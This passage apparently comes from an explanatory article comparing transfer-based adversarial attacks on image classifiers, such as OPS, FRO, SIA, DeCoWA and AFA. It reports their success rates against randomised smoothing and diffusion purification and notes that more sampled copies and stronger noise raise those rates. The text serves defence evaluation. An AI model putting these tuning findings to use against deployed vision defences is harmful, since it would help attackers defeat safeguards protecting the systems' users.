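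*Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, the 2026 revision of the study, adds a random rotation of the whole image by up to 15°. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 21 copies per step, the combined attack, FRO, fooled randomised smoothing 35.8% of the time and diffusion purification 47.6%.

The next table compares these results with the benchmark's. SIA applies different transformations to separate blocks of the image, and DeCoWA warps the image smoothly. All figures are success rates in per cent.

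| Attack | Smoothing, Wang and colleagues | Smoothing, 21 copies | Purification, Wang and colleagues | Purification, 21 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIA | 32.1 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.6 |
| DeCoWA | 43.1 | 32.6 | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| OPS | 69.4 | 36.0 | 88.9 | 31.6 |
| FRO | – | 35.8 | – | 47.6 |

OPS lost almost all of its lead. It was level with FRO against smoothing (a difference of 0.2 points, or two pictures in a thousand) and well behind FRO and DeCoWA against purification. The two studies used different surrogates, but that can hardly explain the drop, because SIA and DeCoWA changed by less than two points against purification while OPS fell by 57.3.

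The number of copies is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues also attacked CaiT, an undefended vision transformer, from a ResNet-18 surrogate. Raising the number of copies from 10 to 101 increased the success rate of OPS from 55.0% to 82.6%. The same change added 16.4 percentage points for DeCoWA, 12.2 for SIA and 11.5 for FRO. OPS has many more combinations to draw from, so it probably needs a larger sample to get a reliable average gradient.

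An attacker can easily process the extra copies, since OPS took 9.5 seconds per picture with 101 of them on an RTX 3090 graphics card. The benchmark's higher figures are therefore more relevant for judging a defence, while the comparison at 21 copies is better for judging the transformations. SSA was not part of that comparison, so its 36.5% against smoothing cannot be ranked against FRO's 35.8%.

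### Different baselines for smoothing

Success rates against randomised smoothing also depend on which smoothed classifier a study used. In Long and colleagues' 2022 tests, the weakest attack succeeded 55.0% of the time, more than twice the lowest rate in the 2026 benchmark. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports rates as low as 19.0% at the same budget, so its smoothed classifier probably made fewer errors on clean pictures than the benchmark's.

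Comparisons within one study avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks designed to find flat regions of the loss or otherwise stabilise the gradient. One of these, their own AFA, samples points up to 48 levels from the current image and needs four gradients for each. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, AFA fooled random resizing and padding 91.3% of the time, about as often as it fooled undefended networks. It succeeded 44.0% of the time against randomised smoothing, the highest rate among the seven attacks with that surrogate.

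The strength of the sampling noise may matter here too. PGN, which also samples up to 48 levels away, fooled smoothing 42.2% of the time, while NCS, a similar attack that samples up to 32 levels away, fooled it 31.3% of the time. The two attacks differ in other ways, but the pattern matches GRA's advantage over SSA in the benchmark. Long and colleagues chose SSA's noise level of 16 mainly for its success against undefended networks, so a stronger setting might work better against smoothing.
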